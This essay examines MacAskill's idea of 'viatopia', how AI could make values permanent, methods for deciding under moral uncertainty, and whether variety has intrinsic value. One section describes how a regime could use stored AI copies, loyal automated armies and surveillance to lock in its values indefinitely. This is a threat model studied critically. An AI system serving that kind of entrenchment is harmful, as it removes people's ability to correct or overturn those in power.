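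*Viatopia*, an essay by MacAskill (Forethought, January 2026), describes a more general goal. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know that higher ground will give them a better view.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of the essay with notes, defines a viatopia more precisely as a society with at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On the scale that puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 0.54 and qualifies, whereas a society guaranteed a comfortable future worth 0.4 does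 not. So a quite dangerous society could meet the definition, although MacAskill's description of a good viatopia includes a very low risk of catastrophe.

That description starts from John Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. Forethought suggests that societies have primary goods too, which could include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and safety from catastrophe. A society also needs to be able to choose its direction, so it should keep many options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. Its institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

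MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims straight for it. People have been designing utopias since Plato, and many of them look dystopian to later generations. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper had called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks superintelligence would bring too many large problems at once for that to work. For example, someone would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

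Freedom and variety matter to this plan mainly because they help a society learn and keep its options open. If people concluded after long reflection that a monoculture was best, a viatopia would let them build one.

### Why a sum over time rewards permanence

Any theory that adds up value over time gives great weight to how long a good future lasts. Suppose a civilisation has the same probability *r* of collapsing each year and can never recover. It can then expect to last

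1 ÷ *r* years.

A society with a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year can expect to last about 1,000 years, and one with a yearly risk of one in a million can expect to last a million. If every year is equally good, cutting the risk from the first level to the second is worth as much as making each year a thousand times better. Adding up welfare would therefore rank a dull society worth 0.01 a year at the lower risk, with an expected total of 10,000, above a splendid one worth 1 a year at the higher risk, with an expected total of 1,000.

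Even a small chance of permanence can account for most of the sum. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance that it falls to one in a million. The expected span is then 10,990 years, and about 91 per cent of it comes from the second case.

By the same arithmetic, a bad future is worse the longer it is expected to last. A regime worth −1 a year, with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, has an expected total of −1 million. A civilisation can also last without keeping the same values or rulers. A totalist who wants it to survive should want its values to last only if they are good enough, which is hard to know in advance.

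### How AI could make values permanent

Regimes have ended because rulers died, subjects rebelled, foreigners invaded or new technology changed what people valued. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence could remove all these sources of change. They call a feature of the future locked in once far fewer outcomes have a real chance of happening than before. This definition covers cases where rulers could change their minds but predictably never will.

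A regime would first have to preserve its values. A written constitution needs interpreters, and their opinions change. An AI trained to apply the constitution could judge new cases, and the regime could store exact copies of the AI and compare them to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a stored digit independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, and a machine restores the majority version every year. With three copies, the yearly chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven, it is about four in ten billion.

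An AI that learns from experience might still drift away from its original goals, so the regime could restart the original version whenever a difficult case came up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Several copies with slightly different experience could also vote, which would cancel random drift but not a mistake they all shared. A very cautious regime could ban any philosophical inquiry that might change its AI's values.

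The regime would then have to defend itself. If it already dominated the world, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could also watch people closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons, creating a rival state or leaving for other stars. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could accept complete stagnation. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless it met powerful aliens.

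Values could also become permanent in other ways. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need police, because engineers could design citizens who would never want to rebel. Ordinary believers could also lock in their values by altering their own minds so that no evidence would shake their faith. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever first receives them may be able to keep them forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that two countries could have their automated armies enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both governments came to regret it.

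Nobody would need all this technology at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post about Forethought's argument, objected that designing new minds would speed up evolution and that groups that froze their values would lose to groups that could still change. That seems right as long as the groups can compete, but competition would end if one power dominated the world or if nobody could conquer a defended star system.

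Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's claim that history shows a pattern of early flexibility followed by rigidity. Finnveden and colleagues base their case on what new technology would allow, so it doesn't depend on that pattern. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers who fear lock-in underestimate the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis. But those institutions relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and an automated army might not refuse them.

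### Fixing values now or waiting

The usual argument against fixing values now is that people don't yet know everything they will come to care about. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of AI systems designed in 2026 that take too little account of digital minds. People might see the mistake by 2050, but the systems could be too entrenched to change.

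A simple model shows when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose a civilisation's present values have a 0.6 chance of being right, and reflection would raise this to 0.9. While people reflect, there is a probability *d* that a war, a coup or some other disaster derails the process. If the right values are worth 1, and wrong values and derailment are both worth 0, fixing values now is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth

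(1 − *d*) × 0.9.

Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of derailment exceeds one-third. That threshold depends heavily on how bad the failures are.

| Value of a future with wrong values | Value of a derailed future | Waiting is better if the chance of derailment is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 per cent |
| −1 | 0 | 75 per cent |
| 0 | −1 | 16 per cent |

If wrong values would still produce a fairly good future, there is less to gain from waiting. If they would produce something worse than extinction, even a dangerous delay may be worthwhile. But if the main risk of waiting is a permanent tyranny, the case for acting soon is stronger.

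The chance of derailment also depends on how long the reflection takes. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance reaches one-third after about 405 years, and at one in a million, after about 405,000 years. A civilisation that wants to reflect for a long time therefore has to become very safe first.

The model assumes that reflection improves people's values, but it could make them worse. If reflection lowered the chance of being right to 0.5, there would be no reason to wait. The model also has a single decision-maker, whereas a country that waits may leave the decision to a rival that doesn't. And it treats the choice as all or nothing, when a civilisation could permanently ban a few terrible things, such as torturing digital minds, and leave everything else open. The ban could be mistaken in some details, but it would close off far fewer good futures than a complete plan would.

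### When theories of value disagree

People would still have to make large decisions during the reflection, before they knew which theory of value was right. One common proposal is to weight each theory by how likely one thinks it is to be true, and choose the option with the best weighted average.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) illustrates this with someone who has one-third credence in Kant's ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism. A lie would spare everyone a trivial embarrassment. Suppose telling the truth scores 10 under Kant's ethics and 1 under utilitarianism, while lying scores −100 and 2. Weighted by credence, the averages are 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying. The person should tell the truth, even though they think utilitarianism is more likely to be correct, because the choice matters much more under Kant's ethics.

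The method requires all theories to share a scale, and Forethought shows how much the result depends on the scale people choose. Its example gives equal credence to three forms of utilitarianism, which differ over whether value has an upper limit and whether it also has a lower one. "Common-sense utopia" is a peaceful solar system of a hundred billion free and happy people.

| Outcome | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
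|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

Averaging across the rows gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.533. Someone using this average should therefore prefer common-sense utopia to a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

But the table puts the best feasible future at 1 for every theory, which assumes that it is better than extinction by the same amount on all of them. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the theory with no ceiling or floor and the theory with only a ceiling, so the worst future could plausibly be equally bad on those two instead. In that case, every number in the first column has to be multiplied by 10,000, and the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the theory with no limits and 1 on the others.

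Suppose people have to choose between two policies. A safety-focused policy gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. The averages are as follows.

| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
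|---|---|---|
| How much better the best future is than extinction | 0.53 | −333 |
| How bad the worst future is, with the first column multiplied by 10,000 | 167 | 1,667 |

The credences and probabilities are the same in both rows, but the choice is reversed.

Variance normalisation is meant to avoid favouring any theory. It measures how much the values of a wide range of possible outcomes typically vary on each theory, then rescales the theories so that this spread is equal. With Forethought's assumptions, the safety-focused policy comes out slightly ahead. But the result depends on the probabilities given to the outcomes when measuring the spread. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside-focused policy scores 0.46 and the safety-focused policy 0.35. If the best future has a probability of 10 per cent, common-sense utopia 50 per cent, the worst future 0.01 per cent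 and extinction the rest, the safety-focused policy scores 0.68 and the upside-focused policy −2.18.

Forethought still prefers variance normalisation to scaling every theory by its best and worst feasible futures. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humans could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Scaling by the extremes would have required anyone who learned this to give theories that set no upper limit on value less than a billionth of their former weight. Baker objects that variance normalisation also has a serious fault, because it ignores how much is at stake on each theory, which the example of the lie depended on.

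If the method takes account of stakes, an unlikely theory can determine the choice of policy. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent credence to the theory with a ceiling and a floor, and 1 per cent to the theory with neither, on the scale where the second theory's best future is worth 10,000. The upside-focused policy then scores about 61 and the safety-focused policy about 6, although the theory they almost fully accept favours safety. A bounded value function therefore doesn't solve this problem for anyone even slightly unsure that value is bounded.

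Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 imagining a parliament instead, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, so the theories don't need a common scale. In this case the safety-focused policy would win by two votes to one. But delegates can also trade votes, so those who care most about the upside might concede this vote in return for control over distant galaxies, which the others hardly need.

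Other philosophers use a bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed. For each policy, they calculate how much better it is on each theory than the outcome without an agreement, then multiply these gains together and choose the policy with the highest product. Changing one theory's scale makes no difference because it multiplies every product by the same amount. But the choice depends on what the outcome without an agreement would be. If it is extinction, the upside-focused policy fails because it is far worse than extinction on the theory with only a ceiling. If it is the worst feasible future, the upside-focused policy has the higher product, about 23,000 against 18,600.

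Each of these methods requires a controversial assumption, so a civilisation has reason to look for policies that do well under several of them, such as one that keeps the best future within reach without a 10 per cent chance of the worst.

### Convergence, trade and compromise

Keeping the future open is worthwhile only if people are likely to use their freedom well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that reflection is unlikely to lead most people both to accept the same correct view and to act on it. People with very different values agree today about goods such as health and wealth, but they may disagree about what to do with them once everyone has plenty. The further people are able to pursue their different values, the further apart their aims could become.

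Moral progress gives some hope, but much of it happened because oppressed people spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but people might find them too strange to act on. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two committed hedonists would still need to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently.

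Great wealth might not make people more generous. So far, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would yield at a 5 per cent return. People who already have everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on others, but some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

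Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who want different things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are totalists. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Some groups could also share resources. If hedonists and people who value wisdom split a galaxy evenly, each group gets half of what it could have had. If they instead fill it with minds that are both blissful and wise, which each group considers 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, each gets 90 per cent.

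Compromise works less well when both groups want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes. A mind designed to be as happy as possible might have almost no wisdom, so a compromise between a group that wants happiness and one that wants wisdom could be nearly worthless to both. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two religions that each want to use every star to worship their own god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

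Threats could also destroy much of the gains from trade. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless another group paid it not to. If a unit of suffering counts 100 times as much as a unit of happiness, carrying out such threats with 1 per cent of all resources would cancel the good done with the other 99 per cent. Trade also depends on who has power at the start. If only a few people do, there may be nobody with the right values among them to trade with. If decisions are made by majority vote, the majority could ban what a minority values most.

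A society that waits for better values before it bargains could miss the best deals. People who still need money might agree to give up distant galaxies for modest comforts, but once rich they might want the galaxies too.

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic, and argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to navigate the far future. A reader of MacAskill's essay similarly suggested that competition policy and taxes on harmful side effects might be enough. Ord replied that people often overestimate what economists' theorems show about markets. Without market failures, markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but billions of people could still be poor. Reaching the best outcome might first require massive redistribution. The reader agreed and suggested adding redistributive taxes. Even then, markets respond to what people with money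 want, so they would help future digital minds only if someone with money cared about them.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent after considering trade and convergence. This estimate is a personal judgment rather than the result of a model, but it suggests that leaving the future open is far from enough to make it good.

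### Objections to viatopia

Keeping the future open requires someone to stop others from closing it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to send a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light. If a thousand groups could launch such probes, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so during the reflection, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. Preventing this might take worldwide surveillance and enforcement, which a dictator would also need to make a regime permanent.

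Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in. They suggest institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill makes a similar point by comparing viatopia to the American constitutional convention, which fixed a process that left room for experiment rather than fixing a particular outcome. But the choice of process can decide the outcome. For example, if only people alive today can vote, they may never extend the vote to digital minds.

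*Why viatopia is important* describes another of MacAskill's ideas, a global constitutional convention that keeps extending its deliberations as its members notice more questions they need to consider. This would avoid a hasty decision, but it would also let the people in charge keep extending their own power for reasons that always seemed good. Forethought thinks a temporary government could become permanent in a similar way. MacAskill's main safeguard is to distribute power widely. He thinks any single democracy might become authoritarian, but a coalition of democracies probably wouldn't. Forethought admits that a society can also be too careful, becoming so meddling and afraid of error that it loses the freedom it needs for progress.

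Crooked Timber also raises the question of who authorised MacAskill and his movement to act as humanity's legislators. Viatopia partly addresses this by leaving the final choice to others, but someone still has to choose the process for making it.

Delay has drawbacks too, though they are small on a cosmic scale. If a civilisation could use its resources for ten billion years, waiting a thousand years would lose about one ten-millionth of the total. Reflection would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of a good future by even a tiny amount. People alive now could lose much more if the delay also kept them from medicines that would have saved their lives. A society could reduce this loss by developing medicine quickly while postponing decisions about other stars, as long as the AI needed for the medicine didn't make lock-in more likely. Another reader, Tristan Katz, thought the priority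 should be to delay superintelligence until people could control it, and worried that attractive descriptions of the world afterwards would give the wrong impression.

Other readers doubted that viatopia was clear enough to guide anyone. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's list of societal primary goods is a fair answer when it comes to goods like safety and knowledge, which are useful for almost any goal. But protopians want those things too, and the reader who favoured markets asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. MacAskill's example was the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, but his list doesn't settle that choice because it includes both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe without ranking them.

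MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time, but the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. They also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and rarely admit it. Wei Dai thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, a society would have to choose how to reflect before it had done that reflection, and relying on a religious council, a popular vote or a superintelligent adviser could lead to very different futures.

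## Does variety matter if nobody experiences it?

Even after long reflection, a society would have to decide whether a future of copies is missing anything important if nobody in it feels that anything is missing. Someone unsure what is good can value variety as a way of finding out, but MacAskill gives it intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on its effects. If two worlds are equally large and every life in both is excellent, he thinks the one whose lives differ widely is better, other things equal, than the one made of copies.

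### Arguments for intrinsic variety

Forethought's draft begins with a thought experiment. A civilisation could produce a moment of love or creative insight so wonderful that people today would give up years of ordinary happiness to feel it once. The same resources could instead produce a different moment that is very slightly better, so the civilisation produces only that one, over and over, and nobody ever experiences the first. MacAskill feels that this would be a tremendous loss.

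People had this intuition long before anyone worried about hedonium. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz all held some version of the principle of plenitude, the view that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile being and not only the best kind. But many thinkers in this tradition already believed that a good God had made a varied world, so they needed variety to be good. Their support for the intuition is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been free to reach either answer.

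Another argument starts from people's reluctance to spend a very long life repeating their single best moment. Hare and the philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed judging an outcome by imagining that you would live through every life in it. Someone who expected to live all those lives would presumably want them to differ.

A commenter on the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* pointed out that this method can also favour uniformity. If people want to keep one religion throughout their lives, the method favours Alice and Bob sharing a religion over having different ones. The argument supports variety only where people want their own lives to vary.

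MacAskill's third argument is that the first instance of an experience may be special, just as Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. A commenter on Forethought's announcement of the view objected with the example of a polar bear that walks a route no bear has walked before. If the walk feels to the bear like any other, its novelty seems to add nothing.

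The forum post suggests why the examples lead to different conclusions. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again seems to have suffered a misfortune, even if she never finds out. Creating something new may be a good that repetition can't supply. An objective list theorist can count that good as part of the musician's welfare, though, so the example doesn't show that variety matters apart from welfare. It also gives little reason to think that repeating a moment of bliss is more like rewriting the song than like eating the ice cream again.

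### Who is better off?

Thornley objects that nobody gains from intrinsic variety. If everyone in a world of copies has welfare 100, making the world varied might lower one person to 90 and leave the rest at 100. *The Reified Referent* quotes Thornley as adding that even the person who chose the varied world wouldn't care about its variety after being born into it. In support, he cites *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after AI has made human labour unnecessary, in which Bostrom (2024) asks how good a utopia is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

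*The Reified Referent* describes two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good for whoever has them. The Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher, although switching worlds would change nobody's welfare. *The Reified Referent* argues that this ranking makes sense only if someone can look into both rooms and enjoy the contrast, and no such person exists. It proposes restating every claim about value in terms of what some being feels, and rejecting any claim that can't be put that way.

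On MacAskill's version of the view, if it takes 10³⁶ copies of an experience to get halfway to its ceiling, and the universe is otherwise empty, the world with the massage is better by only about one part in 10³⁶. But Thornley's objection applies however small the difference is. If the massage were worse by less than that margin, the varied world would still be better overall, even though it would be worse for one person and better for nobody. Someone could avoid this by using variety only to break exact ties, but those are so rare that variety would hardly ever affect a choice.

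MacAskill replies in Forethought's follow-up post that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. If the Pareto principle rules out such claims, it also rules out giving independent weight to art, knowledge or the natural environment. *The Reified Referent* accepts that consequence. It values truth only for its effects on experience, and points out that a rare lizard doesn't know it is rare. Readers who think the extinction of a species is bad in itself will see this consequence as a strong reason not to reject the intrinsic value of variety.

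Thornley's objection also assumes that the same people exist in both worlds. A civilisation designing digital minds would usually be choosing who exists. If it creates a million copies instead of a million varied minds, the varied minds never exist, so they are not worse off. A totalist still ranks the copies higher because their total welfare is greater, and so must accept that one future can be better than another without being better for anyone who exists in both. In such cases, the totalist cannot object to variety in particular on the grounds that nobody benefits from it. The totalist also has to rely on Anonymity, which someone who values variety denies.

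### Whether adding also needs an observer

*The Reified Referent* admits that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either. But it argues that a totalist, like an accountant counting votes, adds nothing to the joys people feel, whereas someone who discounts a joy because it resembles other joys in effect casts an extra vote. A commenter replied that adding is also a choice, since the accountant could instead take an average, focus on the worst off, or count only the happiest life ever lived, and nobody experiences any of those results.

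The commenter is right that people's feelings don't determine how to combine them. Harsanyi's theorem gives a better defence of adding, because it derives the sum from what is good for each person and conditions on rational choice. In a fixed population, any view that gives real weight to variety will sometimes favour a change that is worse for someone and better for no one. Adding never does, and this advantage doesn't depend on the comparison with votes.

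Inequality also seems to be a pattern that nobody has to experience. Suppose the two people in the sealed rooms have welfare 2 and 10 in one world, and 6 each in another. Many people prefer the equal world, even though neither person in the rooms knows how the other is doing. According to the essay, the cases differ because switching between these worlds changes how both people feel, while switching between the meal and the massage makes no one better or worse off.

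This answer works for the priority view, on which the gain of 4 matters more than the loss of 4 because the gain goes to someone worse off. It doesn't work for people who value equality itself. They have to say that 2 and 2 is better in one respect than 2 and 10, although it is better for nobody. Many of them add that the loss of welfare always outweighs this advantage, so lowering the 10 to 2 is never better overall. Someone who values variety can't say the same, since they think variety is sometimes worth a loss of welfare.

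The commenter would accept a worse life so that the universe contained something different, even if no one else benefited, but wouldn't force such a life on others. Few people would object to someone volunteering for this. But a digital mind can't volunteer for the life its designers create it to live, so this attitude gives little guidance about which minds to create.

### From one life to many

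In his second reply to Thornley, MacAskill returns to choices within a life. A person who chooses many different experiences will have some that fall short of the best. The self who has a lesser experience can't reasonably complain, because the life as a whole is richer. MacAskill argues that if the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, someone with a slightly worse life in a varied world can't reasonably complain either.

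He borrows two terms from the philosopher John Broome. On a "disuniting" approach, every moment of experience contributes value independently of the others, which leads naturally to the total view. On a "uniting" approach, all beings are like parts of one collective person, so what has happened in other people's lives can affect the value of what happens in mine. Both approaches play down the boundaries between persons, so doing so doesn't by itself favour variety.

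The analogy is weakest where memory matters. People who choose a varied life can look back on it, compare its parts and learn from them, but the person at welfare 90 gets nothing from the lives of strangers. A fairer comparison would be a long life in which someone forgets each experience as soon as it ends. Variety would then lose some of its appeal, because the next experience would feel new anyway.

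MacAskill offers a more speculative link. Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity or connectedness, brought about by a causal chain. If the causal chain is unnecessary, then someone in a distant galaxy with the same psychology as me is related to me in the way that matters. We might then be parts of one life in some sense, and the value of one part could depend on the other. But it would also follow that if I died today while my double lived on, I would still have what matters in survival, which few people would find reassuring.

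Copies themselves might not accept that they are parts of one life. The forum post's commenters discuss a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and ten different ones, and they guess at what the copies would want, with no real cases to go on. One expects the identical people to argue that they should have priority because there is one more of them. Another thinks that a hundred identical people might prefer to save the only different person over one of their own.

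Research on consumers raises doubts about the preference for a varied life. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) found that people switch to options they like less, even when they would enjoy repeating a favourite more. Yet they rate varied sequences more highly in hindsight. Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed the data in *A Variety of Effects* and found that variety added more to people's enjoyment than the original analysis suggested, though they did not dispute the bias in hindsight. If that bias is real, people may want variety partly because it makes a life more pleasant to look back on. It would then be a mistake to apply that preference to a whole universe, which no one will look back on.

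### Explanations that do without intrinsic value

Another commenter on Forethought's announcement suspects that people who find a world of copies impoverished are failing to hold welfare equal, because they imagine being bored there. The case stipulates that the copies are at least as happy as anyone in the varied world. The welfare figures already include any harm from boredom, so lowering the world's value further for boredom would count that harm twice.

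The commenter with the polar bear reversed the case of the lost moment by asking whether it is better to alternate the worst possible torture with a slightly less bad one, or to have only the less bad one. Almost everyone would choose only the less bad one, even though that option has less variety. This shows that people don't value every kind of variety, but MacAskill's argument requires only that variety among good things is valuable.

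A simpler explanation is that variety is useful. Varied societies explore more, learn more and are harder to destroy with a single shock. But usefulness would justify only as much variety as a civilisation needs. A few planets of varied researchers might do all the exploring while other galaxies contained only copies.

Variety could also be a hedge against being wrong about what is good, but this argument is weak for anyone who maximises expected value. Suppose there are five candidates for the best kind of life, and only one of them is worth anything. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being the right one, filling the universe with a single kind gives a 20 per cent chance of full value. Dividing the universe equally guarantees 20 per cent of full value, which is the same in expectation. If one candidate has a 24 per cent chance and the others 19 per cent each, filling the universe with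 the most likely one has a higher expected value than dividing it equally. So hedging favours variety only for people who dislike risk or want each theory to get a share, and only while they remain uncertain.

A reader of Forethought's follow-up post suggested that people's welfare might depend on living among people who differ from them. A copy of the best-off person in a varied world would remember friends who don't exist in a world of copies. On an objective list theory, false friendships are worth less than real ones, and friendship with a clone may be worth less than friendship with someone different. If so, a world of identical people is worse for its inhabitants than the thought experiment assumes, and even a totalist would want communities of different people.

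That totalist could still copy the communities. Suppose engineers find the best possible planet, with ten billion very different people, and make a trillion exact copies. Everyone has real friends unlike themselves. The reader thinks this future isn't obviously worse than a more varied one. On the Saturation View, it falls far short of the more varied one, because ten billion kinds of life cover only a tiny part of the landscape, however many times engineers copy the planet.

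The copied planets test whether people value variety for its own sake better than a world of clones does, because they leave out boredom, loneliness and false friendship. Someone who feels as much loss at the trillionth identical planet as at the trillionth clone probably values variety for its own sake. If they feel much less, they were probably reacting mainly to how the clones would live.

### Aliens and ancient Egyptians

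Valuing variety for its own sake means giving up separability. If ancient Egyptians or distant aliens have already lived the kinds of lives we are about to create, creating more such lives adds less value, even though the two groups can never affect each other.

MacAskill accepts this but argues that the effect is usually small. One reason is that each life or experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape of types. If two populations P and Q affect no part in common, their values simply add:

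V(P and Q together) = V(P) + V(Q).

On variable-value views, by contrast, the values of two populations almost never add in this way. Suppose the landscape has 10²⁴ equal parts, and humans and aliens each occupy ten billion of them, scattered at random. The expected number of parts they share is

10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ ÷ 10²⁴ = 0.0001,

so there is only about one chance in 10,000 that they overlap anywhere.

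Real experiences aren't scattered at random, though. Egyptians enjoyed bread and shade and grieved for their parents, much as people do now. If we count experiences instead of whole lives, as MacAskill prefers, we overlap with the Egyptians far more. So the effect stays small only if, as he also assumes, similar experiences lose value very slowly as they multiply.

That assumption is enough for the Egyptians. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had two billion experiences, about one for every second of a long life, the total would be 2 × 10²⁰. Even if all these experiences were of the same type, one more would lose far less than a trillionth of its value, because it takes 10³⁶ experiences to get halfway to the ceiling.

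Aliens with digital minds could be much more numerous. The table uses the curve x ÷ (x + S), where S is the welfare of 10³⁶ copies.

| Near-copies that aliens have already made | Value of one more, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 10³⁴ | 98 per cent |
| 10³⁵ | 83 per cent |
| 10³⁶ | 25 per cent |
| 10³⁷ | 0.8 per cent |

Suppose we can use some resources to give either 10 units of welfare to a mind of this type or 9 units to a mind of an entirely new type. If there are no aliens, the first option is better. If aliens have made 10³⁵ near-copies of the first mind, the first option is worth only 8.3 on the same scale, and the second is better. We may never find out whether such aliens exist, because they could be too far away to observe.

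MacAskill thinks this is less strange than it sounds. He argues that if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create something new instead. A commenter on Forethought's announcement answers that MacAskill can't dismiss the problem just because it arises only with enormous numbers, since he treats the Repugnant Conclusion, which also needs enormous numbers, as a serious objection to the total view.

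The commenter has a point, because MacAskill's assurance is much less secure for a civilisation deciding how to fill galaxies, which is when variety is supposed to matter. The assurance holds for anything people do on Earth today, but his view and the total view hardly differ on those choices. The reader who suggested copying an upgraded Earth would rather accept a monoculture than give up separability, because they are more confident in the abstract principle than in reactions to particular cases, while MacAskill is more confident in the reactions.

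### What surveys have and haven't tested

There seems to be no published experiment in which people compare a varied population with an equally happy population of copies. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, but these varied only a population's size and how happy or unhappy its members were.

One of their results bears on the analogy between a life and a population. Some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. Others imagined a world in which everyone alternated between the two states. The 474 participants in the analysis said how much happiness their world needed to be better than nothing. On average, the first group answered that 75.6 per cent of the people must be happy, and the second that people must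 be happy 75.0 per cent of the time.

This suggests that people do judge populations much as they judge single lives, as MacAskill's argument requires. But Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may find the question about a population too hard and answer an easier one about a single life instead. If so, the match comes from a mental shortcut and isn't evidence that the two cases are morally alike.

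Participants also preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they didn't prefer 10 billion to 1 billion. This resembles saturation, but Caviola and colleagues suspect that participants were still worrying about crowding and scarce resources, despite efforts to exclude these. For unhappy populations, participants objected more strongly to a tenfold increase when the numbers were larger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if suffering saturated in the same way as happiness. In any case, participants weren't told how alike the people were. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* questions whether answers to such surveys express meaningful moral intuitions.

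Psychologists have studied reactions to copies more directly, but only using pictures. In six studies reported in *The clone devaluation effect*, Yonemitsu, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) found that images of several people with the same face struck viewers as eerier than images of people with different faces. A follow-up, also called *The clone devaluation effect*, reports that the effect was weaker when the researchers presented the faces as those of twins or other multiple births, and that it didn't occur with dogs. The original researchers concluded that the idea of a duplicated identity disturbs people, not the repeated features. An aversion like this could make a world of clones seem worse than it is, but it can't easily explain the case of the lost moment, which involves no faces and need not involve clones.

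People seek variety across a group, but perhaps not for the group's sake. Ariely reports in *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings* that people eating together ordered more varied dishes than chance would predict. In a study of beer orders, this extra variety could disappear when people had to choose strictly as individuals. A study of wine orders found that people were also trying to gather information and appear unique. These motives don't apply to inhabitants of distant planets who will never meet.

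A better experiment would describe a varied population and a population of copies, and check that participants accept that both are equally happy. It would use written descriptions, since pictures of identical faces might unsettle people, and it would include the trillion copies of a rich planet. If the preference for variety vanished among participants who passed the check, or when whole planets were copied, critics would have good evidence that it rests on imagined boredom or false friendship. If participants still preferred variety in both cases, and chose varied lives at welfare 95 over copies at 100, critics would need a different explanation.

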